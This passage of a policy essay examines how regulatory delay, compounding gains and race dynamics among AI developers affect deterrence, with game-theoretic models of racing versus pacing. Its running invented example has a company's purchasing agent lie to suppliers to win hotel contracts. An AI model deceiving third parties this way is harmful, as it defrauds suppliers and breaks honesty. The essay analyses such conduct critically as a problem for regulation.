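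Uber's opposition helped delay a limit on ride-hailing in New York City by about three years. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of ride-hailing companies. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed customers the long waits it predicted and asked them to complain. The city dropped the plan. By the time it stopped issuing most new licenses in August 2018, the number of for-hire vehicles had risen from about 63,000 to more than 100,000. Existing drivers kept their licenses, so the ride-hailing companies kept their larger fleets, while the rule made it harder for a newcomer to build one.

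Summit could try something similar, because hotels like its savings and its victims are scattered. But popularity works best against a rule that lawmakers have not yet passed. A public campaign would also be harder for Summit to organize, because it would have to defend lying to laundries. And a regulator that can already withdraw a company's permit does not have to wait for a vote.

Companies also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues expect AI-related spending on the 2028 election to far exceed spending on the midterms. It's hard to tell how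 much this spending has delayed new rules, since Congress is slow on most subjects. The midterm results also suggest that voters can outweigh a well-funded industry.

A company can also help write a weak law. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and warns that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. This is one critic's reading of a leaked draft, but a weak law can delay a stronger one, because a legislature that has just dealt with a subject may not return to it for years.

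A federal law could remove rules that already apply. The June 2026 draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. States have often acted faster than Congress. For example, California's governor signed a law on frontier AI transparency in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. None of the three bills now under consideration would override stronger state laws.

Industry pressed for delay in Europe too. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The standards were late, so the high-risk duties might have been delayed even without the request.

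Exemptions for existing products may be the most useful form of delay for a defector. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the EU market when its duties begin to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, and the bans apply to everyone.

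The postponement therefore moved the cutoff for the exemption as well as giving companies more time to prepare. A stand-alone hiring system first sold in mid-2027 would have had to comply under the original dates, but under the new dates it can stay exempt indefinitely if its design doesn't change. Lawmakers made a similar bargain in the US chemicals law of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape and which left about 62,000 substances already in use largely untested.

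The exemption is less useful for a product that has to keep improving. A company that rebuilds its agent every few months will probably make a significant change soon after the deadline, and then it must comply in full. If it stops changing the design to avoid this, competitors will overtake it. The exemption mainly benefits products that go out of date slowly, and it gives their makers a reason to delay improvements, including safety improvements, that might count as a significant change.

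### Rules that come too early

A shorter lag is not always better. The slow negotiations over the EU's 2021 proposal gave lawmakers time to see ChatGPT. If the EU had passed the proposal immediately, its AI law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models just before they became the center of the industry.

Some of the Act's early rules also turned out badly. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Lawmakers later concluded that this rule didn't suit every kind of company and burdened small ones. Under the 2026 amendment, companies only have to take measures that support such knowledge. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", because the original risked putting harmless systems in the high-risk category. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks these changes are mostly superficial.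 In her view, the requirements for high-risk systems are still excessive, and the EU has only given itself more time.

Bad rules can last for decades. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, and Parliament kept that limit for light vehicles until 1896. Lawmakers took only eight months to amend the AI Act, but they mostly changed dates and details. By then, many companies had already spent money preparing for the original deadline.

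General laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection avoid this problem because they do not depend on a particular technology. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Fifteen months later, in February 2024, a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation under existing law and awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars.

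These laws work well when a victim knows about the harm and can prove who caused it, as the airline's customer could. They are less useful when the harm is hidden or falls on the public as a whole. They also usually don't require a company to test an agent or keep records before anything goes wrong.

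## How fast do the gains from aggressive deployment grow, and do they last?

A law that takes six years to apply gives a company six years to use its early profits. This delay matters more if early gains lead to further gains. Summit earns an extra $1,400 a month from each hotel by lying to suppliers. Its total gain grows linearly if the owners spend that money on themselves, but compounds if they use it to win more hotels.

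Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, name several advantages that can build up for a company that deploys AI early. They include user data, the cost of switching to a competitor, and AI that speeds up AI research. Reinvested revenue can have the same effect.

### Money, data and the trouble of leaving

A company can reinvest its revenue in computing power, staff or lower prices, hoping to bring in more revenue. It can only reinvest what is left after costs, and fast-growing AI companies often have nothing left. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in 2025 while its revenue roughly tripled. Growth still helped it, because investors put more money into companies whose sales are rising.

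But reinvestment gives a leader little advantage if its rivals can raise money just as easily, and investors also back companies that are far behind. When Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, it had no product or customers. By July 2025, its Grok 4 model scored close to OpenAI's best model on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

The data loop starts with what users type, correct and reject. The company trains its agent on these records, which improves the agent and attracts more users. Choi and colleagues cite the Portuguese competition authority's view that rare requests are especially useful, because developers cannot anticipate them. They also cite the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who object that the loop is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when learning soon levels off.

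The gains from aggressive deployment may level off early. Aouad and colleagues found that collecting more human comparisons brings only slow improvement. If their formula also held for records of negotiations, Harbor could get 87 percent of Summit's improvement with a tenth as many records (1,000 instead of 10,000). Contracts can also stop companies from using deployment data to improve their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not train on their business customers' data by default.

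Switching costs come from the customer's own effort. A hotel connects the agent to its accounts, gives it a list of suppliers and corrects it until it orders the soap guests like. Switching to a competitor would mean repeating this work, so the hotel may stay even if the competitor is somewhat better or cheaper. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11 percent of businesses had switched AI model providers in the previous year.

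Common standards make it easier to switch providers. In late 2024 Anthropic published a standard way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI adopted it a few months later. A hotel is harder to lock in if it can take its records with it or uses two agents side by side. A capable agent could even do much of the work of switching.

### Growth measured in months

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete. It gives many tasks to both people and AI models, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that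 the best models now manage tasks of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

Some AI companies' revenue has grown at a similar speed. The figures below are annualized, meaning each company scaled about a month of recent sales up to a full year.

| What grew | Period | From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Recent models, to November 2026 | – | About a work week | 3.6 months |
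| Anthropic's revenue | January 2025 to April 2026 | $1 billion | $30 billion | 3 months |
| OpenAI's revenue | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | $6 billion | $20 billion | 7 months |
| Perplexity's revenue | September 2025 to August 2026 | $200 million | $750 million | 6 months |
| Cursor's revenue | January to November 2025 | $100 million | $1 billion | 3 months |

These growth rates cannot last for 33.7 months, the median wait for a federal civil trial. If Anthropic's revenue kept doubling every three months for that long, it would grow about 2,000-fold, to roughly twice the output of the US economy. So anyone using today's growth to value a late penalty has to assume that growth slows well before the penalty arrives.

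The table also doesn't measure how much these companies gained from deploying aggressively. They all grew in a market where demand was rising very fast, and nobody has compared them with similar companies that deployed more cautiously.

The doubling time of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) had also said in March that its horizon estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, partly because it then had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

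*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth may have required little improvement in AI ability.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that the trend describes ordinary work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares projections based on METR's tests with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use agents. For tasks that an agent completes four times out of five, the projected length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Part of this gap may come from tasks in the companies' data that nobody could have completed. But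 deployers need reliability, and a hotel can't leave an agent alone with a week of purchasing that it completes only half the time.

Naam also found that OpenAI's actual figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in three of four measures that progress had sped up, mainly because of models trained to reason step by step. The two findings are compatible because models can improve quickly on problems with a checkable answer while companies are slower to get reliable work out of them.

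### AI that speeds up AI research

Only a developer, a company that builds AI models, can benefit directly from this last loop. It uses its best model and a great deal of computing power for research, which gets it the next model sooner, and that model is better at research.

AI agents have started to help develop AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI researchers gave them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Part of that rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind that figure.

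Those figures measure activity, which can increase without speeding up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined results and found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. However, this was not a controlled experiment, and METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

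Faster research may not lengthen a leader's lead, because followers can speed up too. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader at the old pace. If both now work 1.9 times as fast, the follower reaches the leader's present level in just over three months instead of six. The leader also advances in that time, so the gap in ability stays the same.

The lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than the follower. If the follower progresses at 1.5 times the old pace, the lead grows each year by almost five months of progress at the old pace. After one year, the follower would need about seven months to reach the leader's position, compared with four at the start. No public data show whether any company is extending its lead this way, because developers do not publish comparable measurements.

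Followers can rent the models that a leader sells, so the leader's advantage lies in the models it doesn't release. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on newly published Anthropic data, describes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

Limits on computing power and judgment are the most likely to slow the gains. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because AI research has many potential bottlenecks (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). Its agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found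 none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Ideas or machines

How long a developer's lead lasts depends partly on what produced it. A rival can copy an idea for free once it knows it, but has to pay for its own data center. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more ability out of the same amount of computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that such methods make training about six times as efficient each year, a doubling every four to five months.

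At almost the same time, 机器之心 reported a disclosure by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Choi and colleagues, for example, cite a claim that the computing power used to train the most powerful models has grown tenfold every year, which would leave room for fewer and fewer developers. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 operations. At tenfold growth per year, the figure would have reached 2 × 10^28 three years later, at least 200 times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used.

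Catching up is harder for a newcomer than this makes it look, because a single training run is only part of the cost. Companies also need computing power for the experiments that produce new methods, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A newcomer that learned all of Anthropic's current methods could match today's model and then fall behind again because it lacked the machines.

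Some methods also work well only on large computers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. If part of past algorithmic progress came from using larger computers, AI researchers with a fixed supply of computers would progress more slowly than past progress suggests. Davidson thinks the correction is small because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time.

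Better methods also make it harder for lawmakers to write rules that last. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so it may not cover a model that reaches the frontier with fewer. A legislature can spend years on such a rule, only for new products to fall below its threshold.

### How long does a leading model stay ahead?

Epoch AI's index gives scores and release dates for more than a hundred models up to December 2025. Based on this data, the table shows how long others took to match five leading models, all from OpenAI. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

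| Leading model | Matched by another company | Matched by an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 11.5 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 16 months (Llama 3.1) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 4 months (DeepSeek-R1) | 4 months (DeepSeek-R1) |
| o1, December 2024 | 4 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7 months (Qwen3) |
| o3, April 2025 | 3 months (Grok 4) | Not within 8 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | Not within 4 months |

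Rival companies took almost a year to match GPT-4 but only three or four months to match its successors. The time open-weight models take to catch up has not fallen steadily. The scores are uncertain by several points, which could shift some of these times by months. They also cover only public releases, so a company that holds back its best model for half a year is further ahead than the table suggests.

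New methods spread quickly in this period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that by OpenAI's own figures, the first stage of training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages, especially from teaching models to reason. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning models in four months and published its method. The first stage has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and rivals may find those gains harder to reproduce.

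A developer that keeps releasing new models can also stay three months ahead of its rivals for years. From September 2024 to November 2025, OpenAI had the highest score on the index for all but about a week. Rivals kept matching its models a few months after release, but by then it had usually released a new one.

The companies in the table were all racing. Their record shows that a well-funded competitor can match a leader long before a court would reach trial, but it does not show that a company holding back for safety under a norm of restraint could do the same.

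### Keeping customers and losing the market

Customers don't follow test scores very closely, so market share is a better guide to the gains companies have secured. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but other measures also show OpenAI losing share. According to the web analytics company Similarweb, ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbots fell from about 87 percent to about 65 percent in the year to January 2026, and Google gained most of that share.

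Market growth probably explains how this can be true when Menlo found that few businesses switch. Suppose Summit serves 50 of the 100 hotels that use purchasing agents. If the market triples and Summit wins 40 of the 200 new hotels, its share falls from 50 to 30 percent, even though it has kept every client and grown by 80 percent. Switching costs help a company keep the customers it has, but most of the customers in a young market have not yet bought from anyone.

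The same arithmetic will later favor early leaders, because once nearly every hotel has an agent, a competitor can grow only by persuading hotels to leave their current provider. An early gain is therefore worth more if the market stops growing soon afterward.

OpenAI's early start kept some of its value even though its market shares fell. A company with a quarter of an enormous market can pay a larger fine than one with half of a small market. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, so it became better able to absorb a penalty as its lead over competitors shrank.

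### Companies that rent their agent

Summit and Harbor rent the same agent rather than building their own models. They differ mostly in a few sentences of instructions, and Harbor could copy Summit's in an afternoon.

If it did, hotels would save about the same with either company, and Summit would lose its advantage, possibly within months. The harm to suppliers would continue and get worse, because two agents would now be lying to them. When a gain is easy to copy, companies have less reason to defect, because the gain won't last. But restraint is also harder to maintain, because every competitor can defect as soon as it starts losing clients.

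A company that rents its agent also depends on a supplier that can become a competitor. Cursor, the code editor, relied heavily on Anthropic's models as its revenue grew tenfold in 2025. That May, Anthropic made its own coding agent, Claude Code, generally available. By November, Cursor was still growing, but Claude Code had matched its revenue of about $1 billion a year despite starting two years later.

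The users' advantage can fade even faster. In He and colleagues' study of open-source projects, the extra code that came with adopting Cursor was gone after two months.

Some of a deployer's gains last. A five-year contract binds a hotel to Summit no matter what Harbor does, and Uber's drivers kept their New York licenses after the city stopped issuing most new ones. These gains come from contracts and laws, which a competitor can't get around with better AI. A court trying to undo Summit's advantage could do more by releasing the hotels from their contracts than by making Summit change its agent.

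### Gains that come late or stay small

Many companies never get the early profit. A 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence found that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17 percent a year earlier. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that businesses would cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits and poor risk control. The survey covers all kinds of AI and predates the much stronger agents of 2026, and Gartner's figure is a forecast. Companies may also abandon more projects because trying one now costs little.

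Where projects survive, the costs tend to come before the gains. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains that a company has to retrain people and reorganize its work to benefit from a new technology. The company pays for this immediately, but official statistics count little of the result as output, so productivity seems to fall before it rises. Kristina McElheran and colleagues later found a similar dip among American manufacturers that adopted AI, followed by stronger growth at those that had adopted it early. Their data predate ChatGPT, and today's agents may need less reorganization.

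A penalty weakens as the time between the gain and the payment grows, so a late penalty is more effective when the gain also comes late. If a company waits two years for its first profit and pays a fine after three and a half years, the gap is only eighteen months, and discounting hardly matters over so short a time.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the signs of productivity gains from AI are "debatable and not large". He was looking at the whole economy, where large gains at a few companies can have little effect on the average.

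None of this should reassure Summit's suppliers much. The slow and costly part of adopting an agent is getting it to do useful work at all. Once Summit has done that, telling the agent to push harder costs nothing and brings in money from the first month. This gain also doesn't show up in productivity statistics, because nobody produces anything extra and the money only moves from the suppliers to Summit and the hotels.

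## When does a penalty come too late to change the outcome?

In the invented story, Summit pays its suppliers in month 45. If it has signed most large hotels to five-year contracts by then, the judgment costs it money but it keeps the market. A large enough fine can still deter a company that expects to pay it, even if the fine comes late. But a company that expects to be out of the court's reach by the date of the judgment sees no chance of paying, so p in Becker's rule is zero and no fine is large enough to deter it.

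A simple test compares the delay with the time such a company needs. A penalty can change the outcome only if

detection time + response time < time needed to secure the position

Suppose Summit's agent has to lie for thirty months before enough hotels are locked in. The court acts forty-two months after the first lie, which is a year too late. If the suppliers had stopped quoting to Summit three months after they met at the trade fair, they would have acted fifteen months after the first lie, which is soon enough. The test should therefore use the fastest response that works, which is often not a court's.

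### How nuclear inspectors use the test

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not secretly taking material for bombs. To decide how often to visit, the agency starts from the "conversion time", which its safeguards glossary defines as the time a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The definition assumes the country already has the workshops, has practiced with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb.

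Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the IAEA's goals at the time for how quickly inspectors should notice missing nuclear material. The agency used these goals to decide how often to inspect.

| Material taken | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unused compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
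| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Cochran, a nuclear physicist, thought the conversion times for metal were realistic. He estimated that Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. But he was puzzled that inspectors had a month to notice the theft of material that could become a bomb in ten days. He also objected that even the one-month goal left no time for a response. The agency's staff would have to write a report, its board would have to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and diplomats would then have to apply pressure.

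A country can also take plutonium a little at a time. Cochran estimated that a large plant for reprocessing used fuel could lose a bomb's worth in about a month without anyone noticing, because the loss would be within the plant's normal accounting error. Inspecting more often doesn't help if the measurements aren't precise enough to detect the loss. Summit's agent is similarly hard to catch when it lies only occasionally.

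The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed for response time more directly. It limited Iran's program so that producing enough material for one bomb would take about twelve months. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, supporters defended the twelve months as a buffer that would give other countries time to respond. The negotiators lengthened the time Iran would need, which is the right-hand side of the test, rather than shortening the left-hand side.

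In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs before starting them. If monitors found a forbidden run only after the developer had trained and copied the model, the discovery would be "information, not a warning". He therefore wants chips that report on their use during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious runs, and penalties agreed in advance.

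The test is harder to use for AI because nobody knows how long a company needs to secure a lead. That depends on its rivals, its customers and the next few years of research, whereas engineers can work out how long it takes to cast and machine plutonium.

### A rival that notices too late

Like courts and regulators, competitors can respond to a defector. They can start racing too, and the fear that they will may be enough to stop a company from defecting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how quickly competitors must notice a defection for this threat to deter it. Their paper came out in September, the month AI companies publicly discussed slowing down together.

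In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means developing at speed g, level with the threshold.

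A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. If the hazard rate is below that figure, both firms do better racing together than pacing together, so there is no mutual pacing for a penalty to protect. If the hazard rate is above it, both do better pacing together, but each may still be tempted to race while the other paces.

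Secrecy makes this temptation stronger. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume a rival sees a firm's progress only after a lag L. If a firm starts racing in secret, its rival keeps pacing for a time L before it notices and races too. By then the first firm is ahead by L(1 − g), and it keeps that lead permanently because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

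Let h be a constant hazard rate above the threshold and r the discount rate. The defector's payoff, counted from the day its first secretly developed product reaches the market, is

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + h)s) ds + e^(β(1−g)L) · ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + h)s) ds

The first part covers the period in which the rival is still pacing. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the extra profit from the lasting lead. If neither firm ever defects, each gets

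P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β))

Defection pays if B(L) is larger than P(0). A longer lag raises B(L) but leaves P(0) unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the result depends on the hazard in three ways:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they can sustain it if the lag is no longer than the value at which B(L) equals P(0).
- From (1 − g)α upward, they can sustain it at any lag.

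If the hazard varies with distance above the threshold, the results use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. The middle result also requires the hazard never to exceed (1 − g)α.

This example uses invented numbers, with time measured in years and g = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and r = 0.3. P(0) is then 5, so pacing is worth five times a firm's current yearly profit. With a hazard of 0.15, or about a 14 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing, the defector's payoff simplifies to 6.67 − 2.67·e^(−0.15L). If the rival notices at once, this is 4, which is less than the value of pacing. The payoff matches pacing's value of 5 at a lag of about 3.1 years, when the defector would be ahead by more than a year and a half of full-speed development.

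| Hazard per year | Value of racing if the rival notices at once | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5.56 | None |
| 0.12 | 4.55 | 1.1 years |
| 0.15 | 4.00 | 3.1 years |
| 0.18 | 3.57 | 7.1 years |
| 0.20 or more | 3.33 or less | Any lag |

In this example the hazard matters far more than the lag. A four-month lag, a realistic time to keep a model in-house, raises the hazard needed for pacing only from 0.10 to about 0.107. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that joint racing remains a possible outcome at every lag, so a short lag doesn't guarantee restraint.

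### Why a shared danger can replace punishment

In the last row of the table, pacing survives even if the rival never finds out. The defector gives up on racing because the disaster would destroy its own profits too. This penalty doesn't require anyone to detect the defection or win a lawsuit, and it is the earliest possible because the risk begins on the day the firm crosses the threshold.

The penalty deters a defector only if the defector shares the danger and believes in it. Summit loses nothing if its agent ruins a laundry, so Summit's hazard in the model is zero. A firm that thinks the danger is small will also race, whatever its rival believes. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, so a firm that also cared about harm to the public would pace itself more readily.

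The shared danger can also come too late to restrain anyone. Suppose both firms in the example, with a hazard of 0.15, are already above the safety threshold. They can pause until safety catches up, but while they wait they remain in danger and their profits stop growing. If the wait is longer than about a year, they gain more by racing on. Two firms that would have stopped at the threshold may therefore keep racing once they are far enough past it.

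### Changing the assumptions

The longest tolerable lag depends strongly on the speed of safety research, g. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 extends the lag from 3.1 to about 10.3 years, and lowering g to 0.4 cuts it to about 1.2 years. The model holds this speed fixed, but real companies help to determine it. A company that takes staff off safety work in order to race would slow the threshold's movement.

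The example assumes a permanent lead, which probably makes defection look more attractive than it is. Rivals have typically matched OpenAI's recent leading models within three or four months of release. If the second firm in the example could catch up by copying as soon as it noticed the first one racing, the longest tolerable lag would rise from 3.1 to about 6.8 years. But a company that uses its secret model to speed up its own research might extend its lead even after its rival noticed.

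Fast growth, by contrast, makes firms less willing to slow down. AI companies' revenue has recently doubled every three to seven months. If racing doubled each firm's profit every six months and pacing doubled it every year, the hazard would have to reach about 0.69 a year, a 50 percent chance of disaster within a year, before firms preferred to pace. Such growth can't be permanent in the model, which requires a discount rate above the growth rate, and the recent figures are for revenue, not profit. Still, companies in a boom would need to see an extreme danger before self-interest alone made them slow down.

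There are also more than two AI companies. Suppose each company independently has a one-in-ten chance of believing the danger is negligible. Two companies would then both take it seriously 81 percent of the time, but all six of a group of six would do so only 53 percent of the time. A defector might also hope nobody could tell which of several rivals had moved first.

The model has no regulator, and adding one helps most when the hazard is too small to deter the firms from racing. With a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.67 times current yearly profit if the rival notices at once, compared with 5 for pacing. To deter racing, a fine paid on the first day would therefore need to exceed 1.67 years of current profit. A fine paid forty-two months later would need to exceed about 5.7 years of current profit, because the required fine grows at 35 percent a year. Thirty percentage points of that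 growth come from the discount rate. The other five come from the hazard, which slightly weakens a late fine because a firm that no longer exists can't pay it.

### When a firm can't tell that its rival has stopped

Secrecy can hide restraint as well as defection. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies two firms that each develop at full speed until they decide to stop for good. Only further development creates danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped. Stopping first is risky because the rival keeps gaining ground, and keeps endangering both firms, until it learns that the first has stopped.

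If firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends at a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, and a disaster is then certain. In the simplest version of the model, with the symbols used above, the longest average delay at which every race must end is

(h − α + β)/(rα)

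Fudenberg and Koh use h = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, which gives a limit of fifteen units of time. A hazard of h = 1 means a 63 percent chance of disaster in a single unit of continued development. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to seven units. Under further conditions, fast news also limits how far the firms go past the ideal stopping point, with an expected overshoot at most roughly proportional to the delay.

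Faster news isn't always better, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may never stop. Quick and reliable news then gives each firm a reason to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. In one of their examples, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, but not if it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3. If the delay is shorter still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A moderately fast monitoring system could therefore do harm between rivals who distrust each other, although this result assumes that the firms have no other way to make a promise credible.

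A penalty for defection addresses the September paper's problem of catching a firm that speeds up, but not the July paper's problem of reassuring a firm that wants to slow down. A company with no wish to cheat may still keep racing because it can't verify that anyone else has stopped.

### Deploying before the tests are done

Those two papers treat development as the risky step. Choi and colleagues look at deployment and find that competition can make companies deploy too early or too late.

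In the model, each of two firms can deploy an AI product immediately or spend the first of two periods testing it. If a deployed product is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A firm that deploys a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

Suppose two firms have products built on the same underlying technology, so either both products are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 20 percent, and testing would reveal whether they are. In this invented example, a safe product earns $100 million a period for a firm that serves the whole market, and an unsafe one leads to $500 million in liability. Deploying without testing therefore loses $20 million on average in the first period (80 percent of $100 million minus 20 percent of $500 million). If both firms deploy, they share the profits and the liability equally.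 If only one deploys in the first period, it keeps 70 percent of the market in the second.

| The firm's choice | Its expected profit if the rival tests first | Its expected profit if the rival deploys at once |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | $40 million | $24 million |
| Deploy at once | $36 million | $30 million |

Both firms test and earn $40 million if each expects the other to test, but both deploy and earn $30 million if each expects the other to deploy. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Neither firm is reckless by nature, and both would be better off if they could trust each other to wait.

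The outcome depends heavily on how much of the market the first firm to deploy keeps. If it kept 80 percent, deploying at once would be better whatever the rival did. If it kept only 60 percent, testing would always be better. Anything that makes customers easier to win back could therefore prevent premature deployment without a fine.

Firms may also wait for each other to deploy first. Suppose testing revealed nothing, so firms could learn whether the product was safe only if one of them sold it. With a first-mover share of 60 percent, one firm would deploy and expect $28 million, while the other would wait and expect $32 million. The follower earns more because it enters only if the first product proves safe, so companies that follow an aggressive one may benefit from its mistakes. Choi and colleagues find that this kind of waiting can lead too few firms to deploy early.

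All of this assumes that harm comes to light by the end of the first period and that the company pays immediately. If liability arrived forty-two months late, at a discount rate of 10 percent, a $500 million penalty would have a present value of about $352 million. Deploying without testing would then make about $10 million on average in the first period instead of losing $20 million, and both firms would deploy immediately for any first-mover share above one half. An ordinary delay and interest rate are enough to change the decision here because the original penalty was only slightly larger than necessary.

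### Does falling behind make people reckless?

A penalty may also fail because it takes away the wrong thing. An older paper, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), models developers who earn a small income at each step of a race and a huge prize at the end. Unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback that costs them everything. If an inspector catches them, they lose their income for that step.

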